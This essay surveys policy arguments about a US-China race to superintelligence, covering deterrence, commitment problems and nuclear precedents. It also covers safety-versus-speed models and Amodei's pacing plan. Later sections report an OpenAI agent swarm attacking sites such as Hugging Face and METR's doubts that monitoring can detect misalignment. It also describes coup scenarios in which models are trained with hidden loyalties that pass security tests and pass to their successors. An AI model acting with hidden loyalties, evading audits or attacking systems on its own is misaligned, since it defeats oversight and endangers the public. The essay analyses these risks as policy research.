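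Governments would also struggle to see what their rivals were doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that MAIM requires countries to watch each other's progress, and that this is harder than its proponents admit. Satellite photographs can show a data centre, but not whether its computers are answering customers' questions or designing a new AI. If researchers found a much more efficient method, progress could also speed up without any new buildings.

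*Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, adds that the threat may not be credible. American leaders might doubt that China would bomb a data centre in Texas and risk war with a nuclear power. If China tried something milder first, that might only delay the project. When Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein responded with a larger, secret nuclear weapons programme.

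Another difficulty, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes, is that AI projects would have to be secure enough to keep criminals and terrorists from stealing the models, yet vulnerable enough for rival governments to spy on and sabotage. Aschenbrenner and Amodei both want much better security to stop Chinese theft. If American companies achieved it, China would lose its quieter ways of slowing them down and might have to choose between missile strikes and doing nothing.

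In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that capable countries would probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone adopted MAIM. They see the plan as a way to make such threats less dangerous. This is a reasonable defence of hotlines and agreed warnings, which would help even if the red lines stayed vague. But a government that has to guess when its rival is about to win can still attack too early or too late.

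### The terms offered to China

Aschenbrenner's offer is the easier one for the Communist Party to accept. It combines non-interference and shared benefits, in return for safety rules and a ban on spreading the technology. The Party's leaders would keep their positions and might become more popular as medicine and living standards improved.

For the same reason, the settlement would not secure a free future for the 1.4 billion people in China. Aschenbrenner thinks surveillance and policing tools could make a dictatorship permanent. Those tools might not require superintelligence, and China might develop them from the AI it already had or from the peaceful technology it received. American non-interference would then protect the kind of permanent dictatorship he wants to prevent, though only in one country.

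The promise also conflicts with the rules it is meant to support. To be sure China had no secret superintelligence project, the United States would need to inspect or monitor its data centres, chip factories and perhaps its military laboratories. Chinese leaders would probably call that interference and might suspect the inspectors of looking for targets.

In his 2024 plan, Amodei asks for more. He wants rivals to stop competing with a coalition that promotes democracy and hopes AI will help dissidents in those rivals' countries. An autocrat who accepted these terms would give up the means to resist while the coalition worked for changes that might remove him from power.

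The benefits of a settlement might not make up for the power that China's leaders would probably lose. Rapid economic growth or a treatment for cancer would be good for China as a whole, but those leaders would decide whether to accept. China might also get many of the benefits without joining, by copying medicines and buying products through other countries.

Amodei made the threat to autocracies more explicit in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He recommends giving democracies' intelligence services AI they could use to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". He also suggests that large-scale AI surveillance and propaganda should in some cases count as crimes against humanity. China's leaders already use AI for surveillance, so they could see this as a plan to put them on trial.

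Amodei goes further and suggests that powerful AI might make autocracy unacceptable, as the Industrial Revolution made feudalism unworkable. A government that believed the coalition held this view would have no reason to think any concession would be enough.

He later told Patel that he did not necessarily endorse this idea. In September 2026, Amodei proposed coordination on AI safety that would not require China to become a democracy. That makes the proposal much closer to something China's government might accept, although he still wants strict export controls.

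| | What China would give up | What its rulers would keep | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's deal (2024) | An independent superintelligence project | Control of China | They must trust an American promise, and inspections would limit their independence |
| Amodei's entente (2024) | Competition with democracies | Power at first, with growing pressure for democracy | The coalition would be working for changes that might remove them |
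| Autocracy as unacceptable (an idea Amodei raised in 2026) | One-party rule | Nothing certain | They would have little reason to stop resisting |
| Coordination on AI safety (Amodei, 2026) | Some speed or secrecy in AI development | Control of China and its own AI industry | Each side must check that the other complies |

### Why China might not believe the promise

Even a generous offer might fail because China could not be sure that the United States would keep to it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Fearon gave the best-known account in a 1995 article, *Rationalist Explanations for War*. He argued that because war destroys lives and wealth, there should usually be some peaceful division that both sides prefer to fighting. One reason they may still fight is that power is shifting. The side that is growing stronger can promise to be generous later, but nobody can make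 it keep that promise once it is strong enough to demand more.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the United States and China are dividing security, influence and wealth worth 100 points in total.

- If they fought today, China would have a 40 per cent chance of winning everything, and the war would cost each side 15 points. China could expect 40 − 15 = 25 points and the United States 60 − 15 = 45.
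- If they agreed that China would get 35 points and the United States 65, both would do better than in a war.
- After the United States built superintelligence, China's chance of winning would fall to 5 per cent. A war would then leave China with 5 − 15 = −10 points, so it would rather accept nothing than fight.

If China trusted the United States to keep giving it 35 points, it would take the deal. If China expected the United States to cut that share to nothing within a year or two, it would be better off fighting now for 25. Both countries would lose by fighting, because they would share 70 points instead of 100.

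The example still holds if an American president sincerely promises not to interfere in China, because a later president could have different aims, and AI might by then have made interference easy. The magazine Current Affairs objects that Amodei wants to give more power to an American government that had recently invaded one country and was trying to starve another into submission. A promise of good behaviour would not reassure Chinese officials who saw American policy this way.

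Other countries have regretted similar bargains. Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme in 2003 in return for better relations with the West. In 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, and the rebels killed him. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory after Russia, the United States and Britain promised in 1994 to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014. Ukraine never had full control of those warheads, but neither case would encourage a government to give up a source of power in exchange for a promise.

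Nuclear weapons partly solve the problem. If China would lose 60 points in a war, fighting today would be worth 40 − 60 = −20 points, and China would do better to accept even a bad settlement. This is a strong reason to expect China not to start an open war over AI. Sabotage would change the calculation again, because China might lose only a few points by it and could prevent or delay the shift in power.

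A promise is easier to believe if the weaker side can punish the stronger one for breaking it. China could trust an American offer of non-interference more if it kept nuclear weapons that the United States could not destroy, or had AI good enough to protect its own computer systems. But a decisive American advantage would leave China with neither, so the more complete an American victory China expected, the less it could trust the offer.

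After such a victory, China might have to accept whatever terms it was offered, whether or not it trusted them. The danger is greatest before that point, when China can foresee the victory and still act to prevent it. The United States could reduce the danger by making an agreement early, while both sides can still enforce it, or by giving China benefits that nobody can take back. Aschenbrenner wants to wait until an American victory is clear, and both he and Amodei want to keep the most important technology from China until then.

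The United States could not be sure that China would keep a settlement, either. If the American lead is temporary, China will grow stronger after signing and may want to renegotiate or break the agreement. American officials who expected this would have a reason to ask for harsher terms at the start, such as permanent control of China's chip supply. Those terms would make China less willing to sign.

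### The nuclear monopoly as a test

Aschenbrenner thinks this kind of bargain has worked before. He writes that the United States used its lead in nuclear weapons to set safety rules for the rest of the world, offering help with peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for a non-proliferation system backed by American military power. He calls this the only approach with a record of success, but the history supports only part of his account.

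In June 1946, early in the four-year American nuclear monopoly, US representative Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority control all dangerous nuclear work. There would be inspections, and no country could veto punishments. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and the details of inspection settled later. Neither government would give up its advantage in return for a promise, and the talks failed.

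The monopoly did not make the Soviet Union submissive either. Stalin tightened his control of Eastern Europe, supported a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia in February 1948 and blockaded West Berlin that June. He also hurried to build his own bomb, with help from spies inside the Manhattan Project. Hendrycks and colleagues note that some people proposed preventive strikes on the Soviet Union. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening war to make it accept international control. President Truman's government rejected preventive war, and the monopoly ended without one.

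A supporter of the race could reply that the early American monopoly was weak. The United States had only about ten bombs in mid-1946, its aircraft had to fly long distances to deliver them, and the Soviet army was very strong in Europe. Superintelligence might give its owner a far larger advantage. But a larger advantage would also give China more reason to resist than the Soviet Union had, and China already has nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union lacked during the monopoly.

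The Soviet Union did not go to war to prevent American nuclear dominance, although it knew that the American lead was growing. This is some evidence that China would not attack to prevent American dominance in AI. But the Soviet Union had no good way to destroy the American programme, and it expected to catch up. China can reach American data centres with hackers and missiles, and it might not expect to catch up after an intelligence explosion.

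President Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace more than four years after the first Soviet test, so he made the offer during a contest that neither side had won. The programme helped to create the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957, which the Soviet Union joined. The programme also spread equipment, materials and training that could help countries build weapons. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor. Canada had supplied the reactor and the United States had supplied heavy water for it, both for peaceful purposes.

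This is a warning for Amodei, who compares his plan to Atoms for Peace. A general-purpose AI that designs medicines could also help design weapons, and a government with the model might use it for both. The coalition could reduce the risk by sharing the medicines but not the model. But countries that depended on the coalition for each new product would gain less, and they would know that it could cut them off.

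The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which countries began to sign in 1968, is the best evidence that an unequal bargain can last. Most countries promised never to acquire nuclear weapons in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and the nuclear powers' promise to work towards disarmament. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine countries have them today, and almost every other country still belongs to the treaty.

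But the treaty did not require America's main rivals to disarm. The Soviet Union helped to draft it and kept its weapons. The treaty recognised China as a nuclear power because it had tested a bomb in 1964, and China joined as one in 1992. Most of the countries that gave up the option of building nuclear weapons were smaller, and several of the most capable, such as West Germany and Japan, had American military protection. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed, and North Korea left in 2003 and then tested a bomb.

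An AI treaty modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty might persuade many countries not to build superintelligence, with China as one of the powers enforcing it. But Aschenbrenner wants China to be one of the countries that agree not to build it, as West Germany and Japan agreed not to build nuclear weapons, without the alliance with the United States that made this tolerable for them. No major rival of the United States accepted such terms under the nuclear treaty.

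### Settlements that require less trust

Some strategists want the United States to make an attack less useful instead of hoping that China will accept defeat. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that it is dangerous to expect the first country with AGI to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They recommend that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop defences against new AI weapons, whoever gets AGI first. If both countries could survive being behind for a time, neither would have to treat the other's progress as an emergency.

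In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr similarly prefers mutual restraint, assurance and resilience to threats of preventive war. Resilience is the easiest to begin, because a country can protect its power grid or nuclear command systems without its rival's cooperation. Restraint would require both governments to limit what they build and to find a way to check each other's compliance.

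The White House and China have taken one small step by agreeing on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes in a footnote to his November essay. The hotline would help if an AI system attacked Chinese computers by accident and Beijing had to decide quickly whether Washington had ordered the attack. Neither government has to accept a weaker position to have a hotline, which is probably why they could agree on it.

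## Can a race be won without losing control of the AI?

A democratic victory would be worth little if the winner could not control its AI. Supporters of the race think a long enough lead would give democracies time to make AI safe. Critics think that racing would keep democracies from using that time well, or that no lead would be long enough.

### The lead as a safety margin

Before using a powerful new model, a careful developer tests how it behaves in many situations, studies its inner workings, fixes any problems and tests it again. As Aschenbrenner argues, a country has time for this with a two-year lead over its rival but not with a two-month lead.

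For someone who fears loss of control, this is the best reason to want a lead. It holds even if the lead never brings military dominance. It is also a reason to support export controls, which can lengthen a lead by slowing China down without making American companies hurry.

But the leader can use each month of its lead only once. If American developers used up a two-year lead making their first superhuman model safe, they would have none left for its more capable successor. They would also have to recognise when development had become dangerous and be willing to stop. A government that had told voters it was winning might not want to give up most of its lead, especially if its experts disagreed about whether the model was dangerous.

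Nobody knows how long researchers would need to learn how to control superintelligence. If they need six months, a two-year lead is ample. If they need ten years, a two-year lead is not much better than a two-month one, and the only safe course would be for everyone to wait.

### A model of competing teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2016) presents a simple mathematical model of the conflict between speed and safety. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety builds the AI.

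The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*. Otherwise there is a disaster, and every team gets 0. If the AI is safe, the winner gets 1 and each other team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the best team is ahead of the next by *Δ*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the runner-up can overtake only by choosing a level below *s* − *Δ*. It gains from this if *s* − *Δ* is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, the payoff it expects from letting the leader win, which is true whenever *s* is greater than *Δ*/*e*. The leader therefore sets *s* at *Δ*/*e*, or at 1 if *Δ*/*e* is greater than 1.

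With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. With a lead of 0.6, the chance falls to 40 per cent. So far the model's results match Aschenbrenner's claim that a longer lead makes the leader more careful.

The number of teams matters because the best two are likely to be closer together when more teams compete. The table gives the average chance of disaster for *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1.

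| Teams | Average lead | Disaster if all capabilities are public | Disaster if no team knows any capability, even its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 67% | 50% |
| 5 | 0.17 | 83% | 80% |
| 10 | 0.09 | 91% | 90% |

These percentages follow from the chosen values and are not forecasts. But they illustrate one of the paper's more surprising results, that information can make a race more dangerous. A leader that knows a rival is close behind has to cut back on safety to stay ahead. This counts against Sarah Kreps's suggestion that a more open race might be more stable.

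Jeffrey Ding cites the model in his response to Anthropic's *2028* paper to dispute the claim that a large lead is safer. The formula alone does not refute that claim, since a larger *Δ* makes the leader safer. But *Δ* is the lead over the nearest rival, which for Anthropic and OpenAI is another American company, so even a two-year lead over China might not persuade either of them to slow down. Aschenbrenner would address this problem by merging the American efforts into one project.

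In this formula, halving enmity (*e*) makes the leader exactly as much safer as doubling its lead (*Δ*) does, up to the maximum. Suppose the United States raised its lead from 0.2 to 0.3, but in a way that made China fear an American victory much more, so that *e* rose from 0.5 to 1. The leader's safety level would fall from 0.4 to 0.3. A country that lengthens its lead by frightening its rival could therefore end up taking more risks than before.

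The model leaves out agreements between the teams, and it assumes that safety work only holds a team back. In practice, some safety work also makes AI more useful, because customers want systems that follow instructions.

### Tegmark's "suicide race"

Armstrong and his colleagues assume the winner can choose how safe to be, but Tegmark thinks nobody has that choice yet. In *The Hopium Wars*, he calls the entente strategy a "suicide race", in which both sides lose if either reaches the finish line. The table contrasts this with an arms race, using invented payoffs and listing the American payoff first.

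| | Arms race | Suicide race |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country builds AGI | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| The United States finishes first | 10, −10 | −100, −100 |
| China finishes first | −10, 10 | −100, −100 |

Each country in the arms race wants to finish first and fears finishing second. In the suicide race, finishing first is as bad as finishing second, so a country that speeds up gains nothing and makes the disaster happen sooner.

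The answer depends on Tegmark's premise that companies will build AGI before anyone knows how to control it, and it changes if he is only probably right. Suppose the first country to finish has a 20 per cent chance of losing control. Using the numbers in the table, the United States can expect 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12 from finishing first, so it would be better off if nobody built AGI. But if China were certain to build it anyway at the same risk, the United States could expect 0.8 × (−10) − 0.2 × 100 = −28 from finishing second.

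Tegmark's argument is therefore much stronger as a case for an agreement than as a case for one country to stop alone. The case for stopping alone is stronger if the race itself adds to the danger. If hurrying raised the winner's chance of losing control to 40 per cent, the United States could expect −34 from winning, worse than the −28 it could expect if China won more carefully. Someone who thought Chinese domination nearly as bad as loss of control would put different numbers in the table and might reach the opposite conclusion.

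#### Tool AI as an alternative

Tegmark still wants countries to develop what he calls tool AI, meaning AI that people can control and that helps them achieve particular goals. One example is AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. It earned two of its developers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

Under his plan, governments would allow any tool that met national safety standards. Companies would have to show that their products qualified, as makers of medicines and aircraft do. AGI would not meet the standards until someone could demonstrate how to control it. He thinks the United States and China would each adopt such standards out of self-interest, because neither government wants its own companies to build something that could overthrow it. The two could then press other countries to do the same.

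Critics point out that Tegmark makes control part of the definition of tool AI. Requiring companies to build only tools is then close to requiring them to build AI safely, without specifying how. A harmless assistant might also help someone program a dangerous system. Tegmark accepts that his standards would have to ban assistants that have no restrictions.

Tegmark and some of his critics also disagree about how much proof of safety to require. Tegmark wants numerical limits on the risk, like those regulators demand for nuclear reactors. These critics think that several imperfect safeguards might be enough together, and that only a few of the many possible approaches need to succeed.

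AI tools and agents have become harder to tell apart since 2024. Companies now sell agents that work alone for many hours, and they use the same agents to develop new models. A ban on all AI systems that nobody can reliably control might cover some products already on sale.

### How far developers can rule out misalignment

Tegmark's premise is about future systems, but evidence about current ones is relevant to it. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR examined this claim in October 2026 in its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

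METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less credit to safeguards or to how Anthropic had trained the models. METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

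This is partly reassuring, because an outside evaluator with access to private evidence did not think a catastrophe was likely. But the race is meant to make AI more capable, and safety that comes from limited ability disappears as AI improves.

The review also exposes a weakness in treating a lead as a safety margin, because a leader can use its lead well only if it can tell when a model has become dangerous. If its tests miss the danger, it could continue at full speed even with a two-year lead, believing it had no reason to stop.

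The review shows that in 2026 a leading developer could not demonstrate the kind of control that winning the race safely would require. It covers only one company's models and methods at one time, and better methods might follow, so it does not prove that superintelligence will be uncontrollable.

### Do the reasons for racing also count against it?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman accept two assumptions that lead people to favour a race and ask what else would follow from them. They do not try to show that AI will escape control or estimate how likely that is.

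One assumption is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. Progress would have to come in a very rapid leap for this to happen, because rivals could keep up with gradual improvement. Superintelligence would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence. The other assumption is that governments understand this and act rationally to protect their survival. If they did not understand it, they would have no reason to race.

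On these assumptions, an AI strong enough to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also be a deadly threat to the country that built it, if that country lost control. Katzke and Futerman add that the risk of losing control is in theory highest when capabilities grow extremely fast. An advocate who says a few months' lead will be decisive is therefore predicting conditions that would give developers the least time to notice a mistake.

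They see war as another obstacle, because a country could race without a serious risk of war only if its rivals did not understand what superintelligence could do, did not know about the project, or still believed they could win. The first condition contradicts the assumption that governments are well informed, and a project that needs enormous data centres would be very hard to hide. Rivals would still believe they could win only if the race were close, but the safety argument depends on a long lead. A two-year American lead might give researchers time to work carefully, but it might also give China a reason to attack.

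Even a government that avoided war and kept control of its AI would face a third danger, the concentration of power at home.

#### A trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman conclude that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each country would most like to race while the other holds back, so it is tempted to cheat on any agreement. In a trust dilemma, each country would most like both to hold back, and it races only because it fears that the other will.

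The difference matters because a trust dilemma is much easier to solve. If each country could see that the other was not building superintelligence, neither would want to start. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) likewise argues that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for each country.

But a trust dilemma exists only if governments believe that winning would be very dangerous. The Patriot Post's *AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 President Trump said "whoever wins AI wins" and complained that people were warning about things that would not happen. A leader who thinks that way would see a rival's restraint as a chance to get further ahead. Evidence about the risks could therefore help an agreement as much as inspections would, because it could change what the two governments want.

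Inspections may also be harder than Katzke and Futerman hoped. They expected a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and largely separate from the economy, as in earlier cases where countries had managed to check compliance. But by late 2026, private companies were using the models behind their commercial products to speed up AI research, so an inspector would have to find out what a data centre's computers were working on as well as how many there were.

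Katzke and Futerman's argument is strongest against Aschenbrenner, who makes both assumptions openly. It is weaker against someone who wants a lead in AI for ordinary economic and military reasons. They accept this, since they think the United States can keep a general advantage in technology without racing to superintelligence.

#### *Against racing to AGI*

In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is against a country's own interests because its downsides are greater and its benefits smaller than supporters think. They doubt the winner could completely dominate the losers, and think cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, would secure most of the same benefits with much less risk.

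They argue that racing would make safety research less likely to succeed. Researchers learn by studying one generation of AI before the next arrives, and in a race they would have less time with each. Secrecy would also make it harder for them to check one another's work. The effort to gain a two-year lead could therefore remove some of the safety margin that the lead was meant to provide.

Supporters can answer that China might refuse to cooperate, or agree and then cheat, which would leave a country that had relied on an agreement with neither a working treaty nor a lead. Dung later addressed this question with Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to stop developing superintelligence.

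### Amodei's plan to slow down and stay ahead

Amodei wants democracies to lead in AI and also to develop it more slowly. Pressure was growing inside the industry by the time he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The Straits Times reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed a petition in late July asking the US government to help "deliberately pace" automated AI development. A few days before the essay appeared, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of gambling with people's lives.

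Amodei says he changed his mind because of AI's growing part in its own development and the attacks by OpenAI's swarm of agents. One target was Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. He mentions similar but less serious incidents at other companies, including his own, and thinks every leading developer should act as if the OpenAI incident had happened to it.

He did not support a pause in 2023 because he thought researchers would have learned little from extra time with the models of that time, which could not act on their own for long or deceive people effectively. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are much more useful to study because they are capable enough to misbehave in revealing ways. This reasoning fits the savings view of a lead, since it suggests that a month of delay is worth more now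 than it was three years ago.

He proposes three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of continuing access that employees have. The evaluators check safety practices, report incidents and study how a company trains its models as well as the finished products. Some bank regulators already place supervisors inside banks in this way. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for others.
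2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can check compliance.

Under pacing, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and the evaluators would confirm that they had done so. In the November sequel, Amodei also proposes a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI would develop its successors by itself. He still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In December he told interviewers that he would support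 a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China (Betz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*).

#### How much time the lead would buy

Amodei reconciles the slowdown with the race by having the slowdown last no longer than the American lead, which he wants to protect with stricter export controls and better security. In his second essay he also asks Congress to pass three bills to restrain China, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Mowshowitz agrees with him that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

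The American lead leaves little time to slow down. By Raschka's dates, public Chinese models were two to three months behind American ones in autumn 2026. If that is the true lead, American developers could work at half speed for four to six months before China caught up, which would give them only two or three extra months. If they have better unreleased models, they might gain six months. Both are less than the "extra year or two" Amodei hopes for.

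A longer lead may come too late. Anthropic hopes to have one by 2028, but Amodei feared that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet by September 2027 at the latest. The rest of the extra time would have to come from an agreement with China, so the plan depends on its third and most difficult step.

These figures may be too pessimistic. Chinese developers learn partly from American models, through distillation and published research, so they might slow down too if American companies released new models less often. A month of American delay would then shorten the lead by less than a month. How much less is uncertain, because it depends on how far Chinese companies rely on American work.

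### Does the plan give ground to China?

Many of Amodei's critics think he has already conceded too much. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sees two ways to win the AI race: reach superintelligence first, or publish the open-weight models that everyone else builds on. He thinks Amodei's plan would damage both efforts. A company cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so these models fit badly with a system of inspections and recalls. China already leads in open-weight models. Leavy reports that people downloaded Qwen, a family of Chinese models, three billion times in six months.

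Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg argued a month before Amodei's essay that delaying American models by even a month could endanger the country's lead. The Patriot Post adds that the United States would have to hold back before it knew whether China would do the same.

This objection is weaker than it sounds if Amodei's limit works. American companies that slowed down within the lead could speed up again if China did not follow. The greater difficulty is that nobody knows exactly how long the lead is, so American officials might allow a six-month slowdown when the true lead was three months.

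Some supporters of restraint share part of the worry. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* warns that efforts to hold AI back can do more harm than good if they unwisely give ground to authoritarian governments. International restraint could also leave AI development, and the power that comes with it, in fewer hands.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks why AI companies should regulate themselves. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that kept every company's position unchanged would benefit the leader. Amodei's call for legislation in November partly answers this objection, since a law would also bind Anthropic.

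### Does the plan keep the premise of the race?

Other critics think Amodei has changed the speed of the race without questioning its purpose. Bauschard notices that Amodei describes AI as something that might escape human control, but treats it as a government's obedient weapon when he discusses China. Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances.

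Amodei's position is more consistent than this suggests, because he treats loss of control and Chinese domination as separate dangers. In the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects would run alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing", and that China could dominate democracies militarily even if it avoided those risks. But he assumes that American companies are much safer than Chinese ones, and METR's review gives that assumption only limited support. If the safety of Anthropic's models in July 2026 came mostly from their limited abilities, a Chinese model with the same abilities might have been about as safe.

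Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's strategy as well as to its view of China. Amodei calls the strategy a "Race to the Top": Anthropic sets an example on safety, and competitors feel pressure to match it. Amodei admits it works best when Anthropic leads, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence and encouraging others to do the same, while its safety standards are still far too low. He adds that, by Amodei's own account, a company could set a good example from second place.

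The race premise may also make the agreement that Amodei needs harder to reach. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accuses him of stirring up an AI cold war. A policy adviser's letter in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), makes a milder version of the point. It cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against a common threat. In the terms of *Racing to the Precipice*, Amodei's language could raise enmity while his policies lengthen the democracies' lead.

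Amodei wants any agreement with China to be either highly verifiable or so narrow that cheating would not be catastrophic. A promise to report accidents is narrow enough, because a government that broke it would gain little. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, think that neither country is ready to slow down but that the two still have plenty to discuss. Narrow agreements could build trust, but they would not provide the extra year or two that Amodei wants for safety research.

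Winning a race without losing control of the AI would take a deal on the pace of AI development. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten throttling to bring about a mutual one. Amodei also hopes to negotiate from strength, but if Salib is right, the United States would eventually have to offer China a chance to catch up. It would give up some of the lead that was meant to keep AI development safe in exchange for a mutual slowdown, which could provide far more time.

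## Would the winner remain a democracy?

An American project that reached superintelligence first and kept it under control would secure a free future only if the people in charge answered to voters, courts and a free press for as long as they had the AI. Winning the race would not determine who governs the country ten years later.

Better control of AI adds to this danger. An AI that reliably follows instructions is safer when honest people use it, but it is also what someone planning to overthrow a democracy would want.

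### Why rulers need people who could refuse

Laws protect a democracy only if enough people refuse to help break them. When Communist hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Many of them held back, and lawmakers got inside and voted to end martial law less than three hours after he declared it.

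Civil servants can refuse too. In 1972 President Nixon's White House gave the head of the American tax authority, Johnnie Walters, a list of political opponents to investigate. Walters locked the list in a safe and did not act on it.

Refusal works because rulers need many helpers. Suppose an illegal order requires 20 commanders to cooperate, and each has a 90 per cent chance of obeying, whatever the others do. The chance that all 20 obey is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. If the order requires only two commanders, the chance is 81 per cent. Real commanders influence one another, so one refusal may encourage more, or fear may make everyone obey. Even so, when a plot needs fewer helpers, fewer people can stop it by refusing.

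AI could cut the number of people needed to control a population to almost none. Amodei worries about having too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. The same could happen in policing and intelligence. The East German secret police had about 90,000 employees and even more informers to watch 16 million people. Amodei thinks a powerful AI could read all of a country's electronic messages and list everyone who disagreed with the government, including people who had never said so openly.

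Citizens also have power over a government because it depends on their taxes and they can go on strike. If AI produced most of a country's wealth, a government that controlled the data centres could manage without their taxes or labour.

Developers could train AI to refuse illegal orders as well. Such an AI might be a better safeguard than a human soldier, because every copy would refuse. But whoever controls the training decides what the AI will refuse, and can change that later.

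### Routes to a seizure of power

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take over an established democracy. A president or general might do this openly, by replacing soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that president or general.

The people who run an AI project could also prepare to seize power in secret, by training models to be loyal to them while appearing to serve the customer. A military robot running such a model might pass every security test and then take part in a coup. If the model helped to develop its successors, it might give them the same hidden loyalty.

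Davidson and his colleagues also worry that a few officials or executives might, for a time, be the only people with superhuman AI for designing weapons, hacking, planning and persuasion. They could use it to gain power step by step until nobody could stop them.

These dangers could lead to different kinds of takeover. In the interview *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025), Davidson distinguishes three: a military coup, a private group building its own AI-controlled forces, and elected leaders using AI to dismantle the checks on their power. The last might never look like a coup, because each step could have a legal justification and elections could continue after they had stopped being fair.

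Winning the race could make exclusive access more likely. If one American project had the two-year lead over China that Aschenbrenner wants, and was also well ahead of every other American developer, nobody outside it could match its AI during those two years. Congress, the courts and the public would then lack the comparably powerful AI that Amodei argues is the only defense against AI-controlled drones and cyberattacks.

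*AI-Enabled Coups* proposes safeguards for both developers and governments. Developers would set rules against misuse, train their models to follow them, let auditors check the models for secret loyalties, and share their best systems with several groups. Congress might then have AI as good as the president's to help it oversee the executive. Governments would set principles for their own use of AI and supervise the leading projects more closely. They would also buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that a secret loyalty in one supplier's AI would not be enough to take over the whole army.

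Some of these safeguards conflict with the needs of a race, because every extra group with access to the best AI is another place China might steal it from. Audits may also miss a loyalty that someone has deliberately hidden in an AI. METR was not confident that Anthropic could detect misalignment even when nobody had deliberately hidden it.

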